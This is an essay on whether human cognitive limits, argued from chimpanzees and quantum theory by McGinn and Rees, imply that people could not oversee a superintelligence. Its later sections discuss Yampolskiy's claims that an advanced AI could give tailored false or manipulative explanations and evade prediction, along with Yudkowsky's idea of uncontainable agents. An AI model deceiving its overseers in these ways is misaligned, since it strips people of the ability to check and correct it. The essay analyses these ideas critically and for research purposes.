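# Chimpanzees, quantum theory and superintelligence: the argument from the limits of human understanding

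## The argument and its two sources, Colin McGinn and Martin Rees

The argument from the limits of human understanding starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are clever, but none could learn quantum theory, the physics of atoms and the particles inside them. Human brains also evolved, so there may be truths that no human could learn. A machine with a better mind might learn those truths, and people might then be unable to control it because they could not understand what it was doing.

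Most of the argument's material comes from two British writers. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn, then at Oxford, defined the idea of limits to human understanding and used it to explain why nobody has worked out how the brain produces consciousness. About twenty years later the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, made the comparison with chimpanzees well known. Neither was writing about how to control machines, and they mostly meant different kinds of limit.

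### What Rees said

The earliest traceable source of Rees's best-known wording is an interview for Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), in which a neuropsychologist asked him at the Royal Society what the limits of science were. Rees saw no particular reason why brains that evolved for life on the African savannah should be equipped to understand the deepest levels of reality. He thought it remarkable that people had got as far as quantum theory and Einstein's theory of gravity. But "just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory", he said, there could be "aspects of reality which are beyond the capacity of our brains". The physicist David Deutsch quotes these words in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to reject them. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a review by a writer who takes Rees's side, introduces them as something Rees "once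 wrote" rather than said.

The *Telegraph* reported the remark, which was an answer about science in the interview. In the version on the news site Brahmand, it immediately follows a sentence about alien life in forms that people cannot conceive, so it reads as a comment on extraterrestrials.

Rees had used the comparison before. In Astrobiology Magazine's *Expectations For A Final Theory?* (2005), he said it would be surprising if human mental capacities matched all the key levels of reality, since those of chimpanzees do not, and that understanding some levels may have to wait for "some post-human emergence". He has since varied the animal and the physics. In 2010 he wrote an essay for the London *Times* to accompany his Reith Lectures, part of a yearly BBC series. io9's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human* quotes his suggestion that a unified theory of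 physics, or a full understanding of consciousness, might elude people "just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee". Rees (2010) repeated the line that December in *In the beginning* and guessed that people would reach their limits first with very complex systems, above all their own brains, and only later with the mathematics of space and time.

He put the point more strongly at Sci Foo, a weekend gathering at Google's headquarters, where he told the audience that chimpanzees "cannot appreciate the issues" in quantum mechanics, "much less solve them", according to HuffPost's *Will We Ever Figure It Out?*. The article's closing suggestion that people might build an artificial intelligence to do the understanding for them is its writer's own. Rees made a similar suggestion in his essay *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He predicted that artificial brains could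 arrive at ideas as remote from human thought as string theory, a candidate for a unified physics, is from the thought of a mouse, and that machines will be the ones to "most fully understand the world". Ten years later, in an interview for the podcast Keen On America, he used a monkey as his example and argued for humility, saying that people should accept that some things may lie beyond them and should not invoke God the moment an explanation is missing.

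Even together, these versions make a fairly slight argument. Rees offers a fact about apes, a fact about evolution and a claim about what could be true. He knows the argument is slight, and said he was sticking his neck out when he made it at more length in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (Rees 2014), whose title states the idea he wanted scientists to give up. He also keeps returning to a full understanding of consciousness as a candidate for a truth beyond human reach. McGreevy's *Universe may make monkeys of us all* reports a Dublin lecture in which Rees again said that this understanding may have to wait for a posthuman intellect. McGinn had built a detailed argument around consciousness.

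### McGinn's definition of cognitive closure

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) supplies the definition that Rees's remark lacks. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. Closure is relative to a type of mind, so something closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and something closed to monkeys may be open to humans. McGinn's example of a property closed to monkeys is being an electron, which is very close to Rees's example of chimpanzees and quantum theory. Whether a property is closed to a mind has no bearing on whether it exists. Electrons exist even though monkeys cannot conceive of them, just as the invisible parts of the spectrum exist even though human eyes do not register them.

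McGinn credits this picture of the mind to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky separated problems, which human minds are in principle equipped to solve, from mysteries, which systematically elude them. The distinction rests on the biological idea that a mind, like a body, has a particular structure that suits it to some tasks better than others. McGinn counts how the brain produces consciousness among the mysteries. His position, usually called mysterianism, is that some real problems, above all this one, have natural answers that humans cannot grasp.

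McGinn also distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. Arithmetic is only relatively closed, since people can do it and armadillos cannot, and McGinn supposes that most problems are like this. An argument that machines could solve problems people cannot has to rely on relative closure, because even a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, could not solve an absolutely closed problem.

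### Why McGinn thinks consciousness is closed to humans

McGinn acknowledges that the comparison with animals shows only that closure is possible. He calls philosophers' long failure to explain consciousness suggestive but "scarcely conclusive", because the right genius may not have come along yet. His positive argument works by elimination.

McGinn's argument starts from the assumption that consciousness has a natural explanation. Brains cause conscious states, and McGinn rejects the idea that this is a miracle or a brute fact with no explanation. So the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that accounts for consciousness, and there must be a true theory that describes P. He compares this to the origin of life, which we can be sure has a natural explanation even if we don't know what it is. He then asks whether people could ever form the concept of P, and sees two ways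 they might try, by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.

In his view, introspection cannot reveal P. It acquaints a person with pain, or with the look of yellow, but it does not show how these states depend on the brain. Analysing the concept of pain will not reveal P either, just as reflecting on the concept of life would not explain how living things came from dead matter.

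McGinn adds an argument about bats, an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. People can form concepts only of the kinds of experience that they have themselves. Someone blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can grasp what it is like to perceive the world by echolocation. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would have to explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences. Understanding that explanation would require a concept of those experiences, which people cannot have, so they cannot have the theory. As McGinn partly concedes, this rules out only a general theory that covers bats and Martians, and leaves open a theory of human consciousness alone.

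That leaves the brain. You can look into a living brain and see its shape and colour, but never what its owner is experiencing. McGinn attributes this to the senses, which present things in space, with spatial properties. He thinks no spatial property could let us understand how a piece of tissue feels anything, and he invites readers to try to imagine one that would.

McGinn grants that science often goes beyond what anyone can perceive, so he needs a further step about inference. He argues that scientists form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe. They arrived at the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of ordinary objects and making them much smaller. Extending the spatial things that one sees in a brain only gives more spatial things. Looser kinds of inference do no better, in his view, because the best explanation of physical observations needs only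 physical properties. Consciousness is not among those observations, so explaining them does not require P. McGinn calls this a principle of homogeneity, meaning that inference from what people perceive yields only more concepts of the same sort.

The argument depends most on this step and supports it least. The molecule is an example that suits McGinn's case. The quantum state of a particle looks much less like a shrunken version of anything people have seen, yet physicists formed that concept anyway. McGinn cites quantum theory as a case where science refers to properties that nobody could perceive, but he does not explain how physicists arrived at its concepts. He adds in a footnote that its more arcane parts might lie just within human reach. McGinn also considers experience and the brain separately, whereas a researcher can collect a person's reports alongside recordings from the same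 person's brain and ask what would explain the match. His answer, as far as he gives one, is that concepts drawn from one side cannot explain the connection when people apply them to the other. That may be right, but it nearly restates the conclusion.

### Limits of kind and limits of capacity

If McGinn is right, the obstacle to understanding consciousness is "not the size of the problem but its type". Consciousness appeared early in evolution and is found across the animal kingdom, so he expects the true theory to be fairly simple, probably simpler than some theories people already have. He adds in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the limit, which is the consequence that matters most for machines. In his view, humanity's descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their empirical concepts from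 perception and introspection.

This is a limit of kind, set by the sort of concepts a mind can form. More memory, speed or time would remove a limit of capacity, but not this one.

Rees mostly describes limits of capacity. In 2010 he worried that physicists may never understand the bedrock of space and time "because the mathematics is just too hard". In 2015 he wrote of chemical and metabolic limits on the size and processing power of "wet" brains, which do not apply to silicon. In a later essay for Prospect he considered truths "too complex for unaided human brains". He explained what he meant most fully in an interview for The Naked Scientists' *Martin Rees*, using string theory as his example. A machine might work through the mathematics and calculate the correct strength of gravity or mass of the electron. Physicists would then know that the theory had some merit and could apply it to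 the early universe, but perhaps no human brain would ever have the "Aha!" that they hope for.

Rees came closest to describing a limit of kind in 2014, when he suggested that some of reality may be "intrinsically beyond us", as Euclidean geometry is for other primates. He denied that computers settle the matter, because one can compute a thing without grasping it. For example, anyone who has learnt coordinate geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure, from the short procedure that generates it, though a computer draws it easily. The example is ambiguous, however, because a person with a far larger working memory might be able to picture the set, which would make the limit one of capacity.

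In a later essay on his website, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn broadens closure to include weak memory, narrow attention and trouble with long sentences, and calls it a biological law. He has also changed his mind about its cause. In 1989 he followed Chomsky in thinking it possible that the faculties that make people good at the science of matter also make them bad at the science of mind. He now finds that kind of trade-off unconvincing and attributes the gaps to natural selection, which does not favour abilities that use resources without bringing any benefit. If that is the reason, a machine need not share the human gaps, because natural selection did not build it, though it might have gaps of its own.

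The two sorts of limit lead to different predictions about AI. If people are limited by capacity, machines with more memory and speed should surpass them, first on problems that are merely long and later on theories that no human can hold in mind. If the limit is one of kind, giving more memory and speed to a machine that forms concepts as humans do would bring no progress on the closed problem, however well the machine did on everything else.

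McGinn suggests that a mind might escape this limit if it formed all its concepts, including those of the brain and of consciousness, roughly as people form mathematical ones, by reasoning and without perception or introspection. He says this may be how we should think of God's mind. He leaves open whether such a mind is possible and would not be surprised if no mind could solve the problem. A machine that learns from cameras, instruments and human writing is not an obvious candidate. If it lacks consciousness, it may even be at a disadvantage to people, because McGinn also remarks that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the problem.

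### Problems that a mind can see and problems that it cannot

McGinn and Rees also differ over what a closed mind notices. McGinn describes a "Humean mind", named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of an earlier impression. A mind that worked this way could not form the concept of an atom, because it would never have perceived one. It could observe that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never reach the explanation. McGinn thinks a reasonably intelligent mind of this sort would be permanently perplexed by the physical world, and that people are in the same position with consciousness.

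Rees's chimpanzee has no inkling that there is anything for quantum theory to explain, so the theory does not perplex it. In a passage in The Dish's *The Limits Of Our Understanding* (2012), Rees makes the point with a monkey that is "unaware that atoms exist". In his later essay for Prospect, he applies it to people, writing that there may be phenomena crucial to humanity's long-term destiny that people are no more aware of than a monkey is of the nature of stars and galaxies.

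A Humean mind has some evidence of its own limits, because there are questions it can ask but has never managed to answer. The evidence is weak, since a question can go unanswered for centuries and then be solved. The chimpanzee has no such evidence, and people in its position would have only the analogy with other animals.

The difference also matters for oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what an AI system does or proposes, and to correct or stop it. Overseers in the position of the Humean mind would know which of a machine's results they could not explain, and could decline to act on them. Those in the chimpanzee's position might not notice that such results existed, which is what worries people who talk of strategies that humans could not recognise.

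### The argument in full

Neither writer sets out the whole route from apes to the control of machines. Written out, it runs as follows:

1. Chimpanzees are cognitively closed to quantum theory.
2. Human brains evolved to cope with everyday life, as chimpanzee brains did, so nothing guarantees that they can grasp every truth.
3. Humans are therefore probably closed to some truths.
4. At least some of these truths are only relatively closed, so another kind of mind could grasp them.
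5. A superintelligence could be a mind of that kind.
6. A superintelligence would act on what it had grasped, so some of its plans would rest on truths that are closed to humans.
7. People cannot judge, correct or stop a plan if they cannot grasp the truths on which it rests.
8. Humans could not oversee a superintelligence.

The first three steps restate Rees's remark in McGinn's vocabulary, although the "probably" in step 3 is stronger than Rees's "could be". Rees assumes that other minds could understand more than ours. McGinn agrees about most problems but is unsure about consciousness, and his footnote on frontal lobes is a reason to doubt that greater intelligence alone would be enough for step 5. Steps 6 and 7 come from neither of them. The first five steps concern what minds can understand, but from step 6 on the argument concerns what people can control, so someone could accept the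 first five and still reject the conclusion.

Rees stops at step 5. In 2015 he asked whether intelligent machines would stay docile or go "rogue", and he imagined a computer with goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". But he did not derive that danger from the limits of human understanding, and he has since played it down. He told Keen On America that he was "very skeptical" about AI takeover. He worried more about society's dependence on electricity grids and the internet, whose failure could bring collapse within two or three days. Kundu, in *TL;DR Shorts*, similarly reports that Rees finds the hype about AI exaggerated and would rather people worried about things going wrong than about a superintelligence taking over. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports that his worst nightmare is an engineered pandemic or the breakdown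 of global networks.

These are judgements about which dangers are likely, and Rees offers no argument against step 7 in particular. He also doesn't seem to regard a future that belongs to machines as a disaster in itself. The Trajectory's 2025 podcast interview with him, about what should come after humanity, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

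## Is there a limit to what humans can understand?

The first three steps of the argument infer that human understanding has a limit from the fact that a chimpanzee's does. In Wait But Why's *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, the blogger Tim Urban imagines a group of chimpanzees who live for a million years while the best human teachers try to teach them enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator on their own. Urban is sure they would fail, because a chimpanzee's brain has a ceiling that extra time does not raise. Because humans and chimpanzees are very similar species, he finds it hard to believe that the ceiling vanished in the last few million years of evolution. He pictures intelligence as a staircase with humans somewhere in the middle. A chimpanzee who sees a skyscraper thinks it is part of nature, and people might be just as unable to recognise the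 work of a species two steps above them.

Fodor, one of the two thinkers McGinn drew on, had a more general reason to expect a limit. The philosopher Michael Vlerick describes Fodor's argument, and argues against it, in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014). According to Vlerick, Fodor held that anything that learns must have some built-in structure, since a brick has none and learns nothing. On this view, any such structure makes some beliefs impossible to form, so every mind that can learn is unable to think certain thoughts.

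Neither argument identifies a truth that humans cannot understand. Fodor's leaves open whether the unthinkable beliefs include any important truths, and Urban's depends on how strange it would be if humans were the exception. It would be strange, though, and anyone who thinks humans are the exception ought to explain what changed.

### Deutsch's case that there is no ceiling

Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can, in principle, understand anything that can be explained. He defended the idea in Patel's *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, beginning with hardware. The brain is Turing-complete, he argued, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any computer can run. Brains therefore differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than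 a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Rees supposes that aliens might have brains adapted to concepts that ours could never hold. Deutsch replies that any such special hardware would be a computer. A part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, or love, does so by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the other parts. An artificial device could work out which signals to send, and so give the ability to a person born without that part. If this is right, humans are limited only by capacity in what they can understand.

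The rest of Deutsch's case concerns software. He guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape by altering its brain neuron by neuron, though he thinks this would be highly immoral. If his guess is right, Urban's teachers would fail because lessons cannot install that software, and the size of the chimpanzee's brain would have little to do with it.

But this weakens the hardware argument. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, then universal hardware is not what makes humans special, since apes have it too and understand no physics. Humans might likewise lack some program that no amount of teaching could install. Deutsch needs to show that human software is already universal, but in the interview he mostly assumes this.

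Deutsch also argues that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why, since "maybe we can't" could be said of anything. He accepts that some mathematical propositions are undecidable, because this has been proved. But he says that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could call it f(x) and understand its properties without being able to calculate its values. It is reasonable to demand an explanation from McGinn, who tried to give one. The demand has less force against Rees, who claims only that there could be a limit. Deutsch also concedes that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

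### Computing and comprehending

Rees agreed in Prospect that any process is computable in principle. But his point about the Mandelbrot set, that one can compute a thing without grasping it, is a good reply to the hardware argument. A clerk with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, including one for a mind much better than the clerk's, without understanding anything that mind understood.

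Deutsch could answer that he wants the extra hardware to become part of the person's own thinking. That may work, but Rees's claim was about unaided brains, and this person's brain would have help from the hardware.

Real brains are also finite, whereas a strictly universal computer needs unlimited memory. Deutsch grants this. His example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, some versions of which nobody could solve in the age of the universe. Patel doubted that people could expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch suggests. He also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage, and put the difference down to culture and to what people want to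 learn. Even if he is right that people could understand more with a different upbringing, or with hardware that nobody has built, they still have the limits they have today.

Scientific American's reviewer, the journalist John Horgan, doubts that people understand even the science they already have. He says physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it predicts the results of experiments, and most of them cannot make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense under the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan asks whether an explanation that almost nobody else finds compelling is really an explanation. He exaggerates Deutsch's isolation, since a sizeable minority of physicists favour many worlds, but physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century without agreeing on what it means.

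### Having a true theory and finding it intuitive

Horgan and Deutsch use "understand" in partly different senses. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to a property if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even if they had it.

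People can have an intuitive understanding of something without an accurate description of it, or the reverse. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, made intuitive sense but was false. Quantum theory allows superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps no human will ever find that intuitive, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how subatomic particles behave. Similarly, mathematicians can handle infinity in equations while struggling to imagine endless space.

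Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of arguing for psychological closure and then claiming representational closure. This criticism fits his later remarks about spinning heads better than his 1989 argument, which concerned whether people can form the necessary concept at all. The distinction works well against Horgan. Physicists' bafflement does not put them in the chimpanzee's position, because they have the theory, while a chimpanzee has neither the theory nor any feeling for it. But Vlerick and Boudry's standard for understanding is fairly low. Deutsch thinks that science aims at explanation, and he would not be content with an equation that only gave the right numbers.

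### How far tools and other people extend a mind

Vlerick thinks it is a mistake to estimate human limits from what one person can do by thinking alone, as people often do. McGinn illustrated human limits by remarking that people cannot fly, and Vlerick replies that they fly in aeroplanes. Kant thought that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics and the work of earlier scientists to conceive of them differently. Besides speeding up reasoning, these tools let people replace a concept that had seemed built in.

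*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2019) adds that people can combine these aids and keep inventing more. It concludes that anyone who declares a problem beyond human reach must show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving it. The economist Robin Hanson had made a related argument about groups in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He accepted that individuals may have limits on the complexity they can handle but denied that humanity as a whole does, since groups already understand things that no single member does.

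No mysterian will ever meet the demand that Boudry and colleagues make, because nobody could survey every possible tool. Whether there is a limit therefore remains unproven. Vlerick's own examples also show how tools can fall short. He describes a colour-blind man who learns from his wife which things are red. The man can sort them correctly but still does not know what red looks like. If the tools include computers, a theory that only a machine could hold would also count as something humans understand, and the claim that humans have no limits would be true but trivial.

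### Whether a question guarantees an answer that people can understand

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel tried to show by logic that McGinn's kind of mystery is impossible. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) explains his reasoning. To understand a question, a person must know what would count as an answer. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not, even without knowing the weight. Rats, which cannot grasp trigonometry, are not puzzled by trigonometric problems. So if people can state the problem of how brains produce consciousness, they must be able to understand what would solve it.

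This works for questions about weight because the question fixes the form of the answer. Questions that begin with "why" constrain the answer less. People could ask why children resemble their parents long before anyone had the concept of a gene, but no list of possible answers they drew up would have included DNA. They could have learnt about DNA, so the example does not refute Kriegel, but it shows that people can ask a question well before they have the concepts needed to answer it. McGinn's Humean mind would refute him, since it wonders why hot gas exerts more pressure but can never conceive of atoms. Such a mind is imaginary but not obviously incoherent. Demircioglu's *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2016) also rejects Kriegel's reasoning. Bevandić agrees with Demircioglu on this, but thinks McGinn is wrong for other reasons.

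McGinn's essay *Interrogative Closure* suggests another possibility, that people have only partly managed to ask how the mind relates to the brain. They say that the mind "depends on" the brain or "emerges" from it, but they borrow these words from other subjects, and the true relation may need a concept they lack. Kriegel's rule could then be correct even if people cannot understand the answer. But McGinn cannot say what is wrong with the question, and people could make the same excuse for any problem they had failed to solve.

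Even if Kriegel's rule is right and people could understand the answer, they might never find it. In *Are there unanswerable questions?*, Marzeda asks which two natural numbers humans will never add together. The question makes sense, but nobody will ever be able to answer it, though Marzeda doubts that any mystery of this sort is important. Kriegel's rule also does not apply to questions that nobody has thought to ask. Rees's monkey, for example, has never asked about atoms because it has no idea that they exist.

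### Whether the step from apes to humans can happen again

Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans differ from chimpanzees by a step from zero to one. Humans have symbolic language and chimpanzees have none, and only humans keep improving on their ancestors' inventions. People can go from having no physics to having some only once, though they can keep refining it for ever.

Hanson's version was a reply to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had written that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas a mind with a general language can have things explained to it. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), he admitted to having been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation, but still expected that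 enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important.

Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that people can already describe a computer built around an entire star. Physics limits how much it could compute, and the speed of light sets the delay between one such computer and another. This is a limited kind of understanding, because people could know all this without knowing what the computer was computing, just as an engineer can calculate the capacity of a telephone line without knowing what anyone is saying on it.

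An experiment with apes and small children gives the argument some support. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. *The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same tests, lists ten physical tasks and six social ones. The physical tasks included tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and using tools, and the social ones included learning from a demonstration and following human cues. The results were roughly as follows:

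| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

In one social task, food lay inside a tube. According to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the children copied the experimenter's way of getting it out, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills for learning from and communicating with others, rather than simply having more general intelligence than apes.

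The tie on the physical tasks is less striking than it looks. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports that the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills roughly match those of chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. The social tasks relied on human demonstrators and cues, which probably helped the children. If ravens match great apes in these skills, as *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* claims, the tests may not measure much of what a physicist needs.

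The experiment suggests that humans are much better than chimpanzees at learning from others, even before they start school. That would help explain why Urban's chimpanzees make no progress even after a million years of lessons, since they learn poorly from others. Their limit would still be real, but "more intelligence" would be a poor description of what they lack.

If shared knowledge set humans apart from chimpanzees, machines might gain more from it than humans did. Contributors to an online discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, point out that language models train on far more text than anyone could read. A human expert takes 20 or 30 years to train, whereas an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. An AI that was expert in every field could also notice connections that specialists miss for years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for a single superintelligence made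 up of millions of instances working in parallel.

The person who began the discussion agreed that machines could be much better at sharing knowledge, but was unsure whether that would matter as much as the difference between sharing knowledge and not sharing it at all. No one has a good way to measure this. The advantages on the list are mostly ones of capacity. They could give machines more knowledge than any person has time to learn, but they do not obviously lead to concepts that no person could form. Vinding's argument also has a gap, because there may be steps other than the one that cannot happen twice. We may be unable to foresee what they would make possible, just as animals without language could not foresee what language would make possible.

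### What chess ratings show about the range of ability

Vinding also criticises a popular picture in which an average person and Einstein stand almost together on a scale of intelligence, with future AI far above both. He tests it with chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would have a rating of about 3600, which would put the best human much closer to perfection than to a beginner.

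If a player's rating is D points below an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Carlsen's rating is 718 points below 3600, so his expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 1.6 percent. That is roughly three draws in a hundred games, with losses in the rest. A beginner rated 300 could expect about one point in 2.9 million games against Carlsen.

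The ceiling of 3600 now looks too low, because volunteers who run tournaments between chess programs have rated versions of Stockfish, a leading program, above it. These ratings are not directly comparable with human ones, since the programs play one another, but they are a reason to doubt that 3600 is the limit. Every 400 points added to the ceiling divides the weaker player's expected score by about ten. With a ceiling of 4000, Carlsen's expected score would fall to about 0.16 percent.

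Chess may mislead in other ways. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, which would compress the ratings at the top, because even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Science has no known limit of this kind. Ratings also reflect only results, not whether the loser could follow the reasons for the winner's moves. A gap that looks small on Vinding's scale still means that the weaker player loses almost every game. So although chess is decent evidence that human abilities cover a wide range, it is weak evidence that abilities cannot go much higher.

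### Whether minds form a single ladder

Urban's staircase ranks minds from lower to higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the assumption that minds can be ranked this way. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and worse than humans in others. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and deny that a single capacity underlies it.

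*From AGI to ASI* does use a single scale at its theoretical limit, the Legg-Hutter score, which adds up how well an agent performs across all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. But a higher score does not guarantee that one mind grasps everything a lower-scoring mind does and more, as Urban's staircase requires. A student with a higher average can still fail a course that a weaker student passes.

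Cognitive closure doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale, because McGinn defined it relative to particular properties. Two minds could each grasp something the other cannot, and a machine that made childish mistakes could still have a concept that no human could form. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar possibility, that another intelligence might differ from humans both in what it knows and in the distinctions it uses to organise that knowledge.

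However, minds with different concepts can still reach the same truths. Vlerick imagines one creature that locates a point by its coordinates and another that zooms in through smaller and smaller frames. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can find the same point with the same precision. Vlerick can be sure of this because he understands both methods and can compare them. If a machine had a concept that humans could not grasp, people could not make that comparison.

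## The case that humans cannot oversee what they cannot understand

Some writers argue that if a machine acts on truths we cannot understand, we cannot judge its plans, and so will not know when to stop it. Rees never argued from the limits of human understanding to the limits of human control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) makes one of the strongest versions of the argument in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks a scientist could probably explain quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves more easily than a superintelligence could explain some of its decisions to the cleverest human. He also fears that people will get used to accepting a machine's answers without explanations, and will then fail to notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative.

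### Accurate explanations and explanations that people can follow

Yampolskiy makes two claims about advanced AI. The first is that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second is that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of those decisions, even if the AI gave one. He exempts simple programs, such as those that play noughts and crosses.

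His example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a person to approve or refuse a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts with their weights would not help the applicant much. An explanation could give only the two that mattered most, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

He supports this with a counting argument. He says a useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model but keep everything relevant, and he compares this to lossless file compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without loss. This proves that some strings resist compression, but not that a machine's important decisions are among them. Good explanations also leave things out on purpose. If an applicant's income was so low that the network would have refused the loan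 whatever the other 99 facts were, a one-line explanation is completely true.

Yampolskiy's chess example is also a problem for his argument. He says that an ideal explanation proves that a decision is correct, as when a program justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A person can check such a proof without knowing how the program found the move. Whether anyone can follow the proof depends on its length. There is one line of play to check if the opponent has only one legal reply to each of the first 11 moves, but there are 3^11, or 177,147, if the opponent has three.

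That is a limit of capacity, and most of Yampolskiy's evidence is about capacity too. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He accepts that with infinite time people would, in theory, belong to the same class of computer as the machine, which is close to Deutsch's view. He also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, and it is hard to say what it would mean, let alone which concepts would require it.

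Yampolskiy's point about lies is better. When a small child asks where babies come from, a parent might mention a seed and an egg, or might say that a stork brings them. The first answer is simplified and the second is false, but the child can't tell which is which. He adds that an advanced AI could tailor its false explanations to each listener's weaknesses. People who can follow only simplified explanations would therefore need another way to find out whether the AI was being honest.

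### Predicting moves and predicting results

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, also offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. Premise by premise, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
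3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The third premise is doubtful. Someone who ran a copy of the program would predict every decision correctly without becoming any smarter, like the clerk who carries out a program by hand. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A novice can predict a chess engine's move when it has just one legal move, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance.

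Even if the proof works, it applies to the steps a machine takes, not to their outcome. A novice who cannot predict a chess engine's next move can still be sure that it will win. By the Elo formula, a beginner rated 300 could expect to score about one point in 178 million games against an engine rated 3600. Yampolskiy agrees, noting that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win.

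Chess makes this look more reassuring than it is, because the novice knows the engine's goal and the rules define every result that counts. Outside chess, there are endless ways to reach any goal, and Yampolskiy thinks most of them are unsafe. A person might correctly predict that a machine would cure a disease without knowing what else it would do along the way.

Yampolskiy quotes two replies to Vinge, who had argued that the future becomes unknowable once machines surpass people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict a good deal, since it would reshape the world to suit them. But its values are one of the main things overseers would be trying to discover. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics exclude some outcomes whatever a machine's goals are, which is more useful because it does not depend on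 trusting the machine. Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI is impossible but that people can still work towards safer AI, which is a much weaker claim than that humans could not oversee a superintelligence at all.

### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, describes the problem more carefully. He calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia he helped create, notes that such an agent need not be smarter than people overall, because it might search among options that humans find hard to explore.

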